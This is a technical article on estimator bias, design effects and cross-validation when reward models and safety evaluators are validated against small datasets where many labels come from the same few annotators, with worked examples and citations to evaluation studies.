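# Estimator bias and validation with small, correlated human-judgement datasets for reward models

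## What small human-judgement datasets contain and what validation estimates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Safety testing relies on a related tool, the safety evaluator, which is a classifier or a prompted language model that labels outputs as harmful or not.

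Both stand in for people, so their output has to be checked against human judgements. The usual method is to set some human labels aside and report the percentage on which the model agrees with them. This mostly works with a hundred thousand labels from thousands of people. But much of the work on specialised or sensitive subjects has only a few hundred labels, all produced by the same handful of annotators (the people who give the labels). Labels from one person tend to resemble each other. Statisticians use the term cluster for a group of labels that are correlated because they share an annotator, a prompt or some other source. Clustered labels violate the assumption of independent observations that textbook methods for measuring a model's accuracy rely on.

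### From comparisons to a reward model

In a comparison dataset, an item is a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂. An annotator reads both and picks one, and that choice is one label. (In a rating dataset the item has a single response and the label is a grade.)

To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every response has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where the score r can be any number, turns this into

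P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Only the difference between scores matters. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing on its own.

The score itself comes from a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the end of the text into one number. Training adjusts the weights to make the following log loss as small as possible on average, where y_c is the response the annotator chose and y_r the one they rejected:

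loss = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

Suppose the model gives y₁ a score of 1.2 and y₂ a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. If the annotator chose y₁, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If they chose y₂, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores closer together or swaps their order.

The formula has no term for the annotator. If ten people judge the same pair and seven choose y₁, the total loss is smallest when the score difference is ln(7/3), about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference for y₁. The loss is the same whether the three dissenters misread the prompt or disagreed after careful thought.

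### Checking a safety evaluator against people

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual procedure. The researchers tested the evaluator in VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark for how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and language models that played the users. Three clinicians from a group of six graded the chatbot in each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether it detected the risk and whether it guided the user to human care, which produced 90 × 5 × 3 = 1,350 labels. The researchers and clinicians all work for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark.

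The reference label, the human answer against which a model is scored, was the grade that at least two of the three clinicians had given. Bentley and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same rubric and measured its agreement with the reference labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.87. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77.

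Those respectable figures are averages over all grades. On the grade that matters most, high potential for harm, the four language models tested as evaluators each identified between 77.4% and 84.9% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus had marked. They gave the remaining 15% to 23% a milder grade or none.

### Why the datasets stay small

Expert time limits the size of these datasets. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a test set for reward models that judge computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate a desktop, phone or browser. Three annotators read each recorded run from beginning to end, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The set of 1,019 runs took roughly 800 human hours, or about 47 minutes per run. Text is quicker to annotate but still slow. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), annotators needed 5 to 10 minutes for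 a conversation with ten candidate responses, or some 80 to 170 hours for 1,000 conversations.

Rating harmful content can also be distressing, so an employer can't simply ask each rater for ten times as many ratings. Spring Health's clinicians had access to mental-health support while they rated the conversations about suicide, and the team debriefed them afterwards.

Some events are so rare that a small dataset will contain few examples of them. GPT-4o flagged the sharing of possible suicide methods in 2 of 90 VERA-MH conversations. At that rate, a team would need about 2,250 conversations to collect 50 examples, or 6,750 readings if three clinicians read each conversation.

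Even large projects have humans rate only a small share of their data. Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) wrote 92,908 test scenarios for *CASTLE*, about the safety of students who use chatbots, and judged that human annotation alone would cost too much. Ten experts rated a sample of 4,000, about 4% of the total, to check the language models that did the scoring.

Small datasets are increasingly used to train models as well as test them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which around 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a particular domain. If this is right, the habits of a few experts can shape the finished system as well as its score.

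### A running example: 400 labels from 10 annotators

The calculations from here on use one invented dataset, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. It has 400 labels on comparisons, 40 from each of 10 annotators. A reward model agrees with 280 of the 400 labels, or 70%. Unless stated otherwise, the team trained the reward model on other data and uses these labels only as a test.

The dataset comes in two versions. In version A every annotator gets different items, so there are 400 items with one label each. In version B all ten annotators judge the same 40 items, so each item has ten labels. Version B is crossed data, in which labels are correlated by both annotator and item.

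Version A covers ten times as many prompts, but no two annotators label the same item. When the model's prediction differs from a label, we therefore can't tell whether the item was hard or the annotator unusual. Version B shows where annotators disagree, but it covers only 40 prompts.

Real datasets follow both patterns, and some mix them. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate the same 360 chatbot responses, which is version B with fewer people. The ten CASTLE experts also all rated the same sample. The VERA-MH study mixes the two patterns, with six clinicians rotating through the conversations in groups of three. In nearly all of these datasets, one person judges many items. Yet earlier work on how many annotations an evaluation needs treated the labels on each item as independent of the labels on every other item, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through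 Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026).

### Bias, variance and coverage

The 70% is an estimate, written θ̂. The exact quantity it should measure is the estimand, written θ. If the team could collect the whole dataset repeatedly, it would compute a new θ̂ each time.

- **Bias** is the average of θ̂ over those repetitions minus the estimand: E[θ̂] − θ. If the estimates average 74% and the true value is 70%, the bias is +4 points.
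- **Variance** is the spread of the estimates around their own average: E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]. Its square root is the standard error.
- **Coverage** is the share of repetitions in which the interval around the estimate contains the estimand. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%.

If the 400 labels were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 65.5% to 74.5%. Clustering usually increases the variance by a factor called the design effect, so 2.3 points is close to a best case.

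Bias also reduces coverage, even when the variance is exactly right. If the estimates run 4.5 points too high on average, the lower end of the interval will on average equal the true value, and about half of these nominal 95% intervals will miss it.

### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Two procedures do most of the work on small datasets. K-fold cross-validation estimates how well a model would do on labels it has not seen, when the same dataset has to supply both the training and the test. With k = 10 and the 400 labels, it goes like this:

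1. Shuffle the labels and divide them into ten folds of 40.
2. Set one fold aside and train the model on the other 360 labels.
3. Score the model on the 40 labels in the fold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been the test once.
5. Average the 400 results.

In symbols, for n labels,

CV = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ L(yᵢ, ŷ(xᵢ; T₋ₖ)),

where the inner sum runs over the labels i in fold k, T₋ₖ is the data without that fold, ŷ is the prediction of the model trained on T₋ₖ, and L is the loss. If L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, then 1 − CV is the accuracy. Setting k = n gives leave-one-out cross-validation, with one label per fold. Note that step 2 trains ten different models, and none of them is the one the team will eventually use, which normally learns from all 400 labels.

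The bootstrap answers another question: how much would the estimate move if the data had come out differently? In its ordinary form it treats the dataset as a small copy of the population and draws from it:

1. Make a table with one row per label, marked 1 if the model agrees with the label and 0 if not.
2. Draw 400 rows at random with replacement, so that some rows come up several times and others never.
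3. Compute the share of 1s among the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. (Jafari and colleagues used 2,000 rounds.)
5. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Each resample contains, on average, about 253 distinct rows out of the 400. For the running example, the procedure reproduces the standard error of 2.3 points and the interval of roughly 65.5% to 74.5% given above, because resampling individual rows assumes they are independent, as the formula does.

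### Three things that "70% accurate" could mean

Everything so far has depended on imagined repetitions, so it matters what changes from one repetition to the next. Let c(i,a) be 1 if the model agrees with annotator a on item i, and 0 otherwise. A team might want at least three different averages of c.

| Estimand | What stays fixed | What is new | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, same annotators | The 10 annotators | Items | A company whose own policy team will keep setting the standard |
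| Same items, new annotators | The items | Annotators | The owner of a fixed benchmark who wants to know whether another panel would reach the same result |
| New items, new annotators | Nothing | Both | A developer who will release the model to the public |

For a model trained on other data, the plain 70% is an unbiased estimate of all three, provided that the items and annotators are random samples from the populations of interest. The variance, and therefore the interval, differs among the three. Bentley and colleagues calculated their interval of 0.75 to 0.87 by resampling conversations while keeping the same six clinicians. It therefore applies to new conversations with those clinicians, and the result with six different clinicians could fall outside it.

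The psychiatrists' ratings show how much a result can depend on the choice of annotators. One of Jafari and colleagues' 1-to-5 scales measured how well a response stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Another rated the same responses and spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. A useless evaluator that always answers 2 would agree with the first psychiatrist on 92% of the responses and with the second on almost none.

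Leaving out one annotator can also change how models rank. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports on a benchmark for emotional writing in which three annotators judged 290 items. Gemma 3 27B ranked first with all three annotators, and also when the second was left out. Without the first annotator, Claude 3 Haiku won. Without the third, Mistral Large won and Claude 3 Haiku came last.

Cross-validation overestimates accuracy on new annotators when the model has learned the preferences of the annotators who test it. In version A, suppose the annotators wrote their own prompts, and the style of a prompt identifies its annotator. Five of them choose the longer response 70% of the time, and the other five choose the shorter one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns each person's preference and agrees with 70% of the held-out labels in cross-validation. That figure is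 correct for new prompts from the same ten people, apart from the slight handicap of training on 360 labels instead of 400. For a new annotator from a population that is also evenly divided between the two preferences, the model has no information about which preference applies, so its expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%. The cross-validation estimate is therefore unbiased for the first estimand in the table but 20 points too high for the third.

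Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) prove in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out fold is related to its training data in the same way as future cases will be related to the training data. In their standard case, every cluster has its own random shift, such as an annotator who is always a little stricter than the rest. Ordinary cross-validation needs no correction when future labels come from the same clusters, and they complain that the literature often rejects it for correlated data even then. It generally does need a correction when future labels come from clusters with new shifts, because the prediction and the held-out label both reflect the same annotator's shift during cross-validation and so agree more than they would for a new annotator.

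They worked with squared error, whereas a reward model uses yes-or-no labels and a log loss. Their condition for unbiasedness still applies, since it only requires that two distributions match. Their correction formula does not carry over directly, but *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the approach to classification and deep networks.

The gap can be large in real data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, trained a classifier to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors. With data from two people and a random split, its error was 2%. When they trained on one person and tested on the other, the error was 27%. With 30 people, the error on new people fell to between 7% and 9%, while the random split still gave about 2%. The people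 in that study produced the sensor readings and did not judge anything, so we can infer little about annotators from the size of the gap. But the cause is the same, because a model that can recognise the person can predict well while learning less about the task.

Saeb and colleagues conclude that the split should imitate the intended use. For new annotators, this means a grouped split, which keeps all of an annotator's labels on the same side. If the team in Version B instead shuffles its 400 labels and cuts them into ten folds, nearly every held-out label belongs to an annotator and an item that the model has already met in training. The resulting figure is the accuracy on new pairings of familiar annotators and items, which is not one of the three estimands in the table.

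## How repeated labels from one annotator reduce information

An annotator's fortieth label usually adds less information than the first, but the standard error of 2.3 points for the running example was calculated as if they added the same amount. If the reward model's preferences happen to be similar to an annotator's, it will agree with more than 70% of that person's labels, and another forty labels will mostly confirm what the first forty showed. The loss of information depends on how much the model's agreement rate varies between annotators.

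### Splitting the score

Let c(i,a) again be 1 if the model agrees with annotator a on item i, and 0 if not. The usual statistical model writes this score as a sum:

c(i,a) = μ + uₐ + vᵢ + eᵢₐ.

μ is the average agreement over all annotators and items, 0.7 in the example. The annotator effect uₐ is how far agreement with annotator a lies above or below μ, and vᵢ is the same quantity for item i. The residual eᵢₐ is whatever remains. The three terms average zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances σ²_A, σ²_I and σ²_E add up to the total variance σ². For a yes-or-no score that averages 0.7, σ² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

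The intraclass correlation is the annotators' share of that total:

ρ = σ²_A / σ².

It is also the correlation between two scores from the same annotator on different items, since uₐ is the only effect the two scores share.

For the running example, assume ρ = 0.05. Even with this small correlation, the annotator effects have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.21), or about 0.10, so the model agrees with some annotators about 60% of the time and with others about 80%.

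### The design effect

Take k annotators with m labels each, all on different items, as in version A. The average score contains km item effects and km residuals but only k annotator effects, because each uₐ enters m times. Its variance is therefore

Var(c̄) = σ²_A/k + (σ²_I + σ²_E)/(km).

Replace σ²_A with ρσ², and the other two variances with (1 − ρ)σ², and this becomes

Var(c̄) = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

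The part before the bracket is the variance of km independent labels, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

In version A the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The 400 labels therefore carry about as much information as 136 independent labels, and the standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 62% to 78%, which is still somewhat too narrow because there are only ten annotators.

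More labels from the same ten people help very little. As m grows, the second term of the variance shrinks towards zero, but σ²_A/k doesn't change. The standard error can't fall below √(ρσ²/10), about 3.2 points, and the effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, which is 200.

| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
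| 10 | 40 | 400 | 2.95 | 136 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 4.95 | 162 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 20.95 | 191 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1.95 | 205 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 |

Twenty annotators who give 20 labels each provide more information than ten annotators could, no matter how many labels those ten gave. *Two Emojis of Difference* similarly concluded that only more annotators, not more data, could make the results from its three-person panel more reliable.

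Asking several people about a single item causes no such problem. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that if a team samples m annotators independently for one item, the share who prefer a given response has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the share in the whole population. The trouble starts when the same people go on to the next item and take their tastes with them. (In version B, the ten labels on each item also share an item effect, which adds a further term to the variance.)

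A company that only wants to match its current ten annotators can ignore the floor of 3.2 points, because those annotators' effects are part of what it wants to measure. The standard error is then √(0.95 × 0.21/400), or 2.2 points.

The design effect also does not measure bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a fraction f of annotators whose state while working shifts their judgements by δ. This shifts the average by fδ whatever the correlation between labels, and correlation only makes the shift harder to estimate. The paper adds that annotators often share a vendor, a region and working conditions. If these affect their judgements, ten annotators from one vendor provide less information than ten independent annotators, and even 3.9 points is too small.

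### Measuring the effect in a dataset

A team doesn't need to know ρ in advance to correct its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula, borrowed from the social sciences, that works directly on the scores:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is score i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The triple sum adds the products of the deviations from the average for every pair of scores in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, most products are positive and the standard error grows.

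When every annotator gives the same number of labels, dividing the standard deviation of the model's agreement rates with the ten annotators by √10 gives nearly the same standard error. Miller's formula gives a value about 5% lower because it divides by 10 where the usual standard deviation divides by 9. If annotators made no difference, the ten rates would still have a standard deviation of about 7.2 points by chance, with forty labels each. With ρ = 0.05, the expected standard deviation is about 12.4 points, and the standard error is 12.4/√10, or 3.9 points, as before.

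The rates of ten annotators give only a rough estimate of how much annotators vary. If the true spread is 12.4 points, a sample of ten will typically show a spread between 7 and 18, which corresponds to a ρ between zero and about 0.13. A team that finds no sign of annotator effects among ten people therefore can't rule them out.

Miller applied the formula to benchmarks in which the clusters are related questions. On DROP, where several questions refer to the same passage, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 clusters, each containing the same maths question in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That ratio of 1.88 implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. These figures don't measure annotator effects, but they show how much the correction varies between datasets.

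### Which correlation to use

The ρ in the design effect is the ρ of the quantity the team is averaging, which here is agreement between the model and the label. This ρ can differ a lot from the ρ of the labels themselves.

Suppose a safety evaluator flags half of all items as harmful. Strict annotators call 90% of the flagged items harmful and 50% of the others. Lenient annotators call 50% of the flagged items harmful and 10% of the others. The strict group labels 70% of all items harmful and the lenient group 30%. If the groups are equally large, annotators account for 16% of the variance in the labels (ρ = 0.2²/0.25 = 0.16), and with 40 labels each the design effect would be 7.2. But the evaluator agrees with each group on 70% of items, so ρ is zero for agreement and the agreement rate needs no correction.

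Raw labels can also understate the correlation. In the earlier panel, half of the annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 70% of the time. If each pair is shown in random order, every annotator picks the first response half the time, so the raw labels show no annotator effect. But a reward model that always prefers the longer response agrees with 70% of one group's labels and 30% of the other's, which gives a ρ of 0.16.

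Averages can be much more stable than individual labels in real data too. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that it had 227 annotators. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts gave the same label as each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet switching between the groups typically changed a language model's win rate by only about 1.9 points. Many of the disagreements cancel out in an average, but a reward model trained on the individual labels would be exposed to all of them.

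Comparing two reward models requires yet another ρ, that of the difference between their scores. Suppose the two give the same answer on 80% of items, and consider two possible panels, each half one kind of annotator and half another:

- **Careful and careless annotators.** On the 80%, careful annotators agree with the shared answer 80% of the time and careless ones 60%. On the other 20%, all of them side with the first model 60% of the time. Each model's accuracy has a ρ of about 0.03. The difference between the models has a ρ of zero, because carelessness costs both models the same.
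- **Annotators who like long or short answers.** On the 80%, everyone agrees with the shared answer 70% of the time. On the other 20%, the first model picks the longer response and the second the shorter one. Half of the annotators choose the longer response 90% of the time, and the other half 10%. Each model's accuracy again has a ρ of about 0.03, but the difference has a ρ of 0.13.

With ten annotators and 40 labels each, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points for the first panel and 5.5 for the second. Reporting a separate ρ for each model wouldn't reveal this. Miller addresses this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every item and applying the clustered formula to the differences.

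### Stable disagreement and noise

When two annotators disagree about an item, they may hold different opinions, or one of them may have answered carelessly and would answer differently if asked again. The model above cannot separate these cases, because an annotator's opinion about a particular item ends up in the residual eᵢₐ with the noise. Separating them requires some annotators to judge the same item twice.

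Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what can be learned from repeated labels by one annotator. If a choice of y₁ counts as +1 and a choice of y₂ as −1, an annotator who would choose y₁ 80% of the time has an average of 0.6 on that item. M is the mean of these averages over all annotators, and τ is their variance. τ is zero if everyone has the same tendency and large if people have firm but different opinions.

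Two labels disagree when their product is −1, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − E[product])/2. For two different annotators the expected product is M². For two separate judgements by one annotator it is M² + τ, because the same personal average enters twice. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other leaves

D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

Suppose 70% of labels on an item favour y₁. Then M is 0.4, and two different annotators disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If annotators reverse their own choice 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44. The total variance of a label on this item is 1 − M² = 0.84, so stable differences between annotators account for 0.44 / 0.84 = 52% of it, and noise accounts for the rest. Asking the same annotator again would reduce the noise, but only new annotators can average out the stable differences.

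Without repeated labels from each annotator, a 70–30 split could come equally well from identical, undecided people or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences. It could also come from annotators who see no difference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. Repeated labels can't distinguish these annotators from undecided ones, but a "no preference" option can.

The identity requires the two judgements to be independent apart from the annotator's stable tendency. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which lowers D_same and makes disagreement look more stable than it is. The obvious estimate of τ is also biased low in small samples, by an average of (1 − M²)/n, where n is the number of single labels used to estimate M. With ten labels on the item above, a τ of 0.44 would be estimated at about 0.36.

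A small team can't realistically estimate τ for each item separately. Under a deliberately conservative error bound proved by Saravanan and colleagues, getting the error below 0.2 with 95% confidence would take about 880 repeat pairs and 3,500 single labels on one item. But the identity also holds for averages over items, so a hundred repeats spread across a dataset can still give a useful overall estimate.

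Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, but there is evidence of considerable noise in real annotators' scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't reflect stable preferences. They searched two datasets for near-identical items that the same person had scored from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of the scores for prompts with equivalent meanings were more than 15 points apart.

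In PluriHarms, annotators who were less consistent than the median also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Dropping noisy annotators therefore changes the standard of harm in the dataset as well as reducing noise.

### Published shares

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators. There are figures for related tasks, but the term itself causes confusion. Papers on annotation quality usually report the share of variance between items, where a high value is good news. The design effect uses the share between annotators, where a high value is bad news. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) sets out the two standard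 versions of the item figure:

ICC(A,1) = σ²_I / (σ²_I + σ²_A + σ²_E) and ICC(C,1) = σ²_I / (σ²_I + σ²_E).

The second leaves out the annotators' variance. If a paper reports both, the annotator share follows as 1 − ICC(A,1)/ICC(C,1).

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) is the largest analysis of safety judgements. The researchers collected verdicts of safe, unsure or unsafe from 252 annotators on 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 annotators judged each conversation. In the simplest statistical model, each annotator and each conversation has an effect on a hidden scale of perceived harm, and two thresholds on that scale separate the three verdicts.

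The paper reports standard deviations of 2.33 for annotators and 2.44 for conversations. These appear to be exponentiated, like the other entries in the same table. A parallel table, for conversations that experts had graded for harm, includes a correlation above 1, which would be impossible without exponentiation. Taking logarithms gives 0.85 and 0.89. With the residual variance fixed at 1, annotators account for about 28% of the variance and conversations for 32%. Converting the ends of the published intervals gives ranges of roughly 25–33% and 30–34%. The two shares add up to 60%, close to the 59% of variance that Homan and colleagues report their model explains.

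So who judged a conversation mattered almost as much as which conversation it was, even after the researchers had removed 31 annotators as unreliable. The 28% applies to a hidden scale and must be converted to give ρ for a yes-or-no label. If half of the verdicts are "unsafe", the equivalent correlation is (2/π) × arcsin(0.28), or about 0.18. That figure applies to the verdicts and is weak evidence of a model's agreement with them. A team can measure that agreement on DICES-350, a public set of 350 safety conversations that *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes. The same 123 annotators rated every conversation, and the data identify each of them.

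*Two Emojis of Difference* reports a similar share for its benchmark of emotional writing. Annotators account for 29.1% of the variance among the random factors, items for 7.3%, and differences in how particular annotators react to particular items for 22.9%. These shares are very imprecise because they come from only three annotators. Even under ideal conditions, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from three people runs from about a quarter of the estimate to forty times it.

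Preference votes show strong annotator effects as well. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people read pairs of stories and voted for one story in each pair. Annotators contributed more variance than story pairs in 12 of the 18 combinations of models and questions. That count may be too high, because the estimate for story pairs was exactly zero in six of the 18, which often happens with little data. Still, readers' overall preference for GPT-5 over GPT-4o looked almost certain when the researchers allowed only for variation between story pairs, but was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for variation between annotators.

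MultiPref is the closest match to the running example. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives each MultiPref annotator a reliability score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The mean is 0.646, and most scores lie between 0.5 and 0.8. We can roughly estimate ρ by treating these scores as agreement rates. This gives a ρ of about 0.025 if "most" means 95% of annotators, and about 0.10 if it means two thirds. Both estimates are probably too high, since some of the spread comes from annotators with very few labels. The 400 labels of version A would be worth about 200 independent labels if ρ is 0.025, and about 80 if it is 0.10.

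## Cross-validation with few examples

Cross-validation has trouble with small datasets even when every label is independent. To see that trouble on its own, suppose for now that the 400 labels come from 400 different annotators, each judging a different item, and that the team trains its reward model on these same labels. (For a model trained on other data, the earlier standard error of 2.3 points would be correct.)

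### Training on fewer examples

K-fold cross-validation trains each of its models on n(K − 1)/K examples, while the final model learns from all n. Models usually improve with more data, so the cross-validated error is a little too high on average. If err(n) is the expected error of a model trained on n examples, then

bias = err(n(K − 1)/K) − err(n).

In a hypothetical example, a model trained on n examples has an error rate of err(n) = 0.25 + n^(−1/2), where 0.25 is the share of labels it would get wrong even with unlimited data. With 100 examples, the final model has an error rate of 35%. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80 examples at a time and gives an average estimate of 36.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points too high. Two-fold cross-validation trains on 50 and gives an average estimate of 39.1%, which is 4.1 points too high.

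| Folds | Overstatement with n = 100 (points) | Overstatement with n = 400 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| n (leave-one-out) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With 400 labels, the curve gives an error of 30%, as in the running example. The bias from ten-fold cross-validation is 0.3 points, which is small compared with the standard error of at least 2.3 points.

The bias was somewhat larger in simulations by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) in *Cross-validation*. In five classification settings with 90 to 200 examples, ten-fold cross-validation overstated the error by 0.5 to 1.9 points. (One sentence in the paper describes the estimate as typically smaller than the true error, but its tables and an appendix show the opposite.) Bates et al. warn that the bias can be appreciable for methods that pick a few useful features out of many, because a small change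 in sample size can greatly change how these methods behave.

They also propose a correction. If the error follows a curve of the form a + b/n, the improvement from 90% to 100% of the data is 0.8 times the improvement from 80% to 90%. A team can therefore measure the improvement from 80% to 90% and multiply it by 1.8 to estimate the improvement from 80% to 100%. The invented curve has a different form, but the rule still works well on it. With n = 100, the error falls by 0.64 points between 80 and 90 examples, so the rule gives a fall of 1.15 points between 80 and 100, compared with a true fall of 1.18. In a real dataset, both measured errors are noisy estimates, so the correction is noisy too.

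### Why the fold scores are correlated

Any two of the ten models in the running example share 320 of their 360 training labels. If the dataset contains a misleading pattern, most of the models will learn it. Each label is also used to test one model and train the other nine, so an odd label causes an error in its own fold and shifts the other nine models slightly in the wrong direction. The 400 errors are therefore correlated, even though the labels are uncorrelated.

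In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004), Bengio and Grandvalet describe this correlation with three numbers. The first, a₁, is the variance of a single error. The second, a₂, is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which come from the same trained model. The third, a₃, is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is

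Var(CV) = (1/n) a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n) a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) a₃.

In the running example, a₁ is 0.21 and the three weights are 1/400, 39/400 and 360/400. The usual standard error of 2.3 points treats a₂ and a₃ as zero. If both were 0.001, the correlation between any two errors would be less than half a percent, but the standard error would be 3.9 points, because these small correlations add up over 79,800 pairs of errors.

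An obvious response is to estimate a₂ and a₃ from the errors themselves. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimator based on one run of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data. The obstacle appears as soon as one tries to build such an estimator from squares and products of the errors. Let μ be the expected error. Then:

- the square of one error has an expected value of a₁ + μ²,
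- the product of two errors in the same fold has an expected value of a₂ + μ²,
- the product of two errors in different folds has an expected value of a₃ + μ².

The estimator has to give a₁, a₂ and a₃ the same weights as the variance formula does. Those weights add up to 1, so its expected value is Var(CV) + μ². Removing the extra μ² would require an unbiased estimate of μ², which can only be built from the same squares and products, and each of these adds an unknown variance or covariance.

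The theorem does not rule out an estimator that is slightly biased but still useful, and a team can also make assumptions about the data or run cross-validation more than once. An older proposal is to split the data in half and cross-validate within each half, which gives two estimates from separate examples. According to Bates and colleagues, the resulting standard errors are typically much too large, because every model trains on less than half of the data.

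### The average model and the model at hand

A team that has trained a reward model wants to know how often that particular model will be wrong. Bates and colleagues call this error Err_XY, where X and Y are the features and labels of the training data, and use Err for its average over all the training sets of the same size that the team might have collected. The two differ because some training sets happen to produce more accurate models than others.

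Cross-validation turns out to be better at estimating Err. Bates and colleagues prove this for linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant variance. The argument has three steps:

1. The true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through the estimated coefficients.
2. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the labels and the fitted values. Adding a linear function of the features to all the labels changes every prediction by the same amount as the label, and leaves the held-out errors as they were.
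3. In this model, the coefficients and the residuals are independent once the features are fixed.

For given features, then, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the error it is supposed to measure. A team could learn just as much about its own model by cross-validating on a second set of labels for the same items. Suppose a procedure usually produces reward models with 70% accuracy, but an unlucky sample has produced one with 66%. Under these conditions, cross-validation would still give about 70% on average, apart from the training-size bias, and would not show that this model is worse than usual.

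If the number of features stays fixed while the dataset grows, the difference between Err_XY and Err soon becomes negligible compared with the ordinary sampling error. But the difference remains as important as the sampling error if the number of features grows in proportion to the dataset.

The proof covers linear regression, not reward models. In simulations with logistic regression, the correlation between the estimate and Err_XY was small but higher than for least squares. With ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, it reached about 15%. Bates and colleagues suggest that a model that overfits less leaves the held-out data "fresher". Their experiments don't include a fine-tuned language model, which might do better or worse.

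The direct way to measure a particular model is to test it on labels it was never trained on. Holding back 80 of the 400 labels gives a standard error of 5.1 points, more than twice the best case for the full set, and leaves only 320 for training. If the team then retrains on all 400, the result again applies more to the average model than to the final one.

### Intervals that are too narrow

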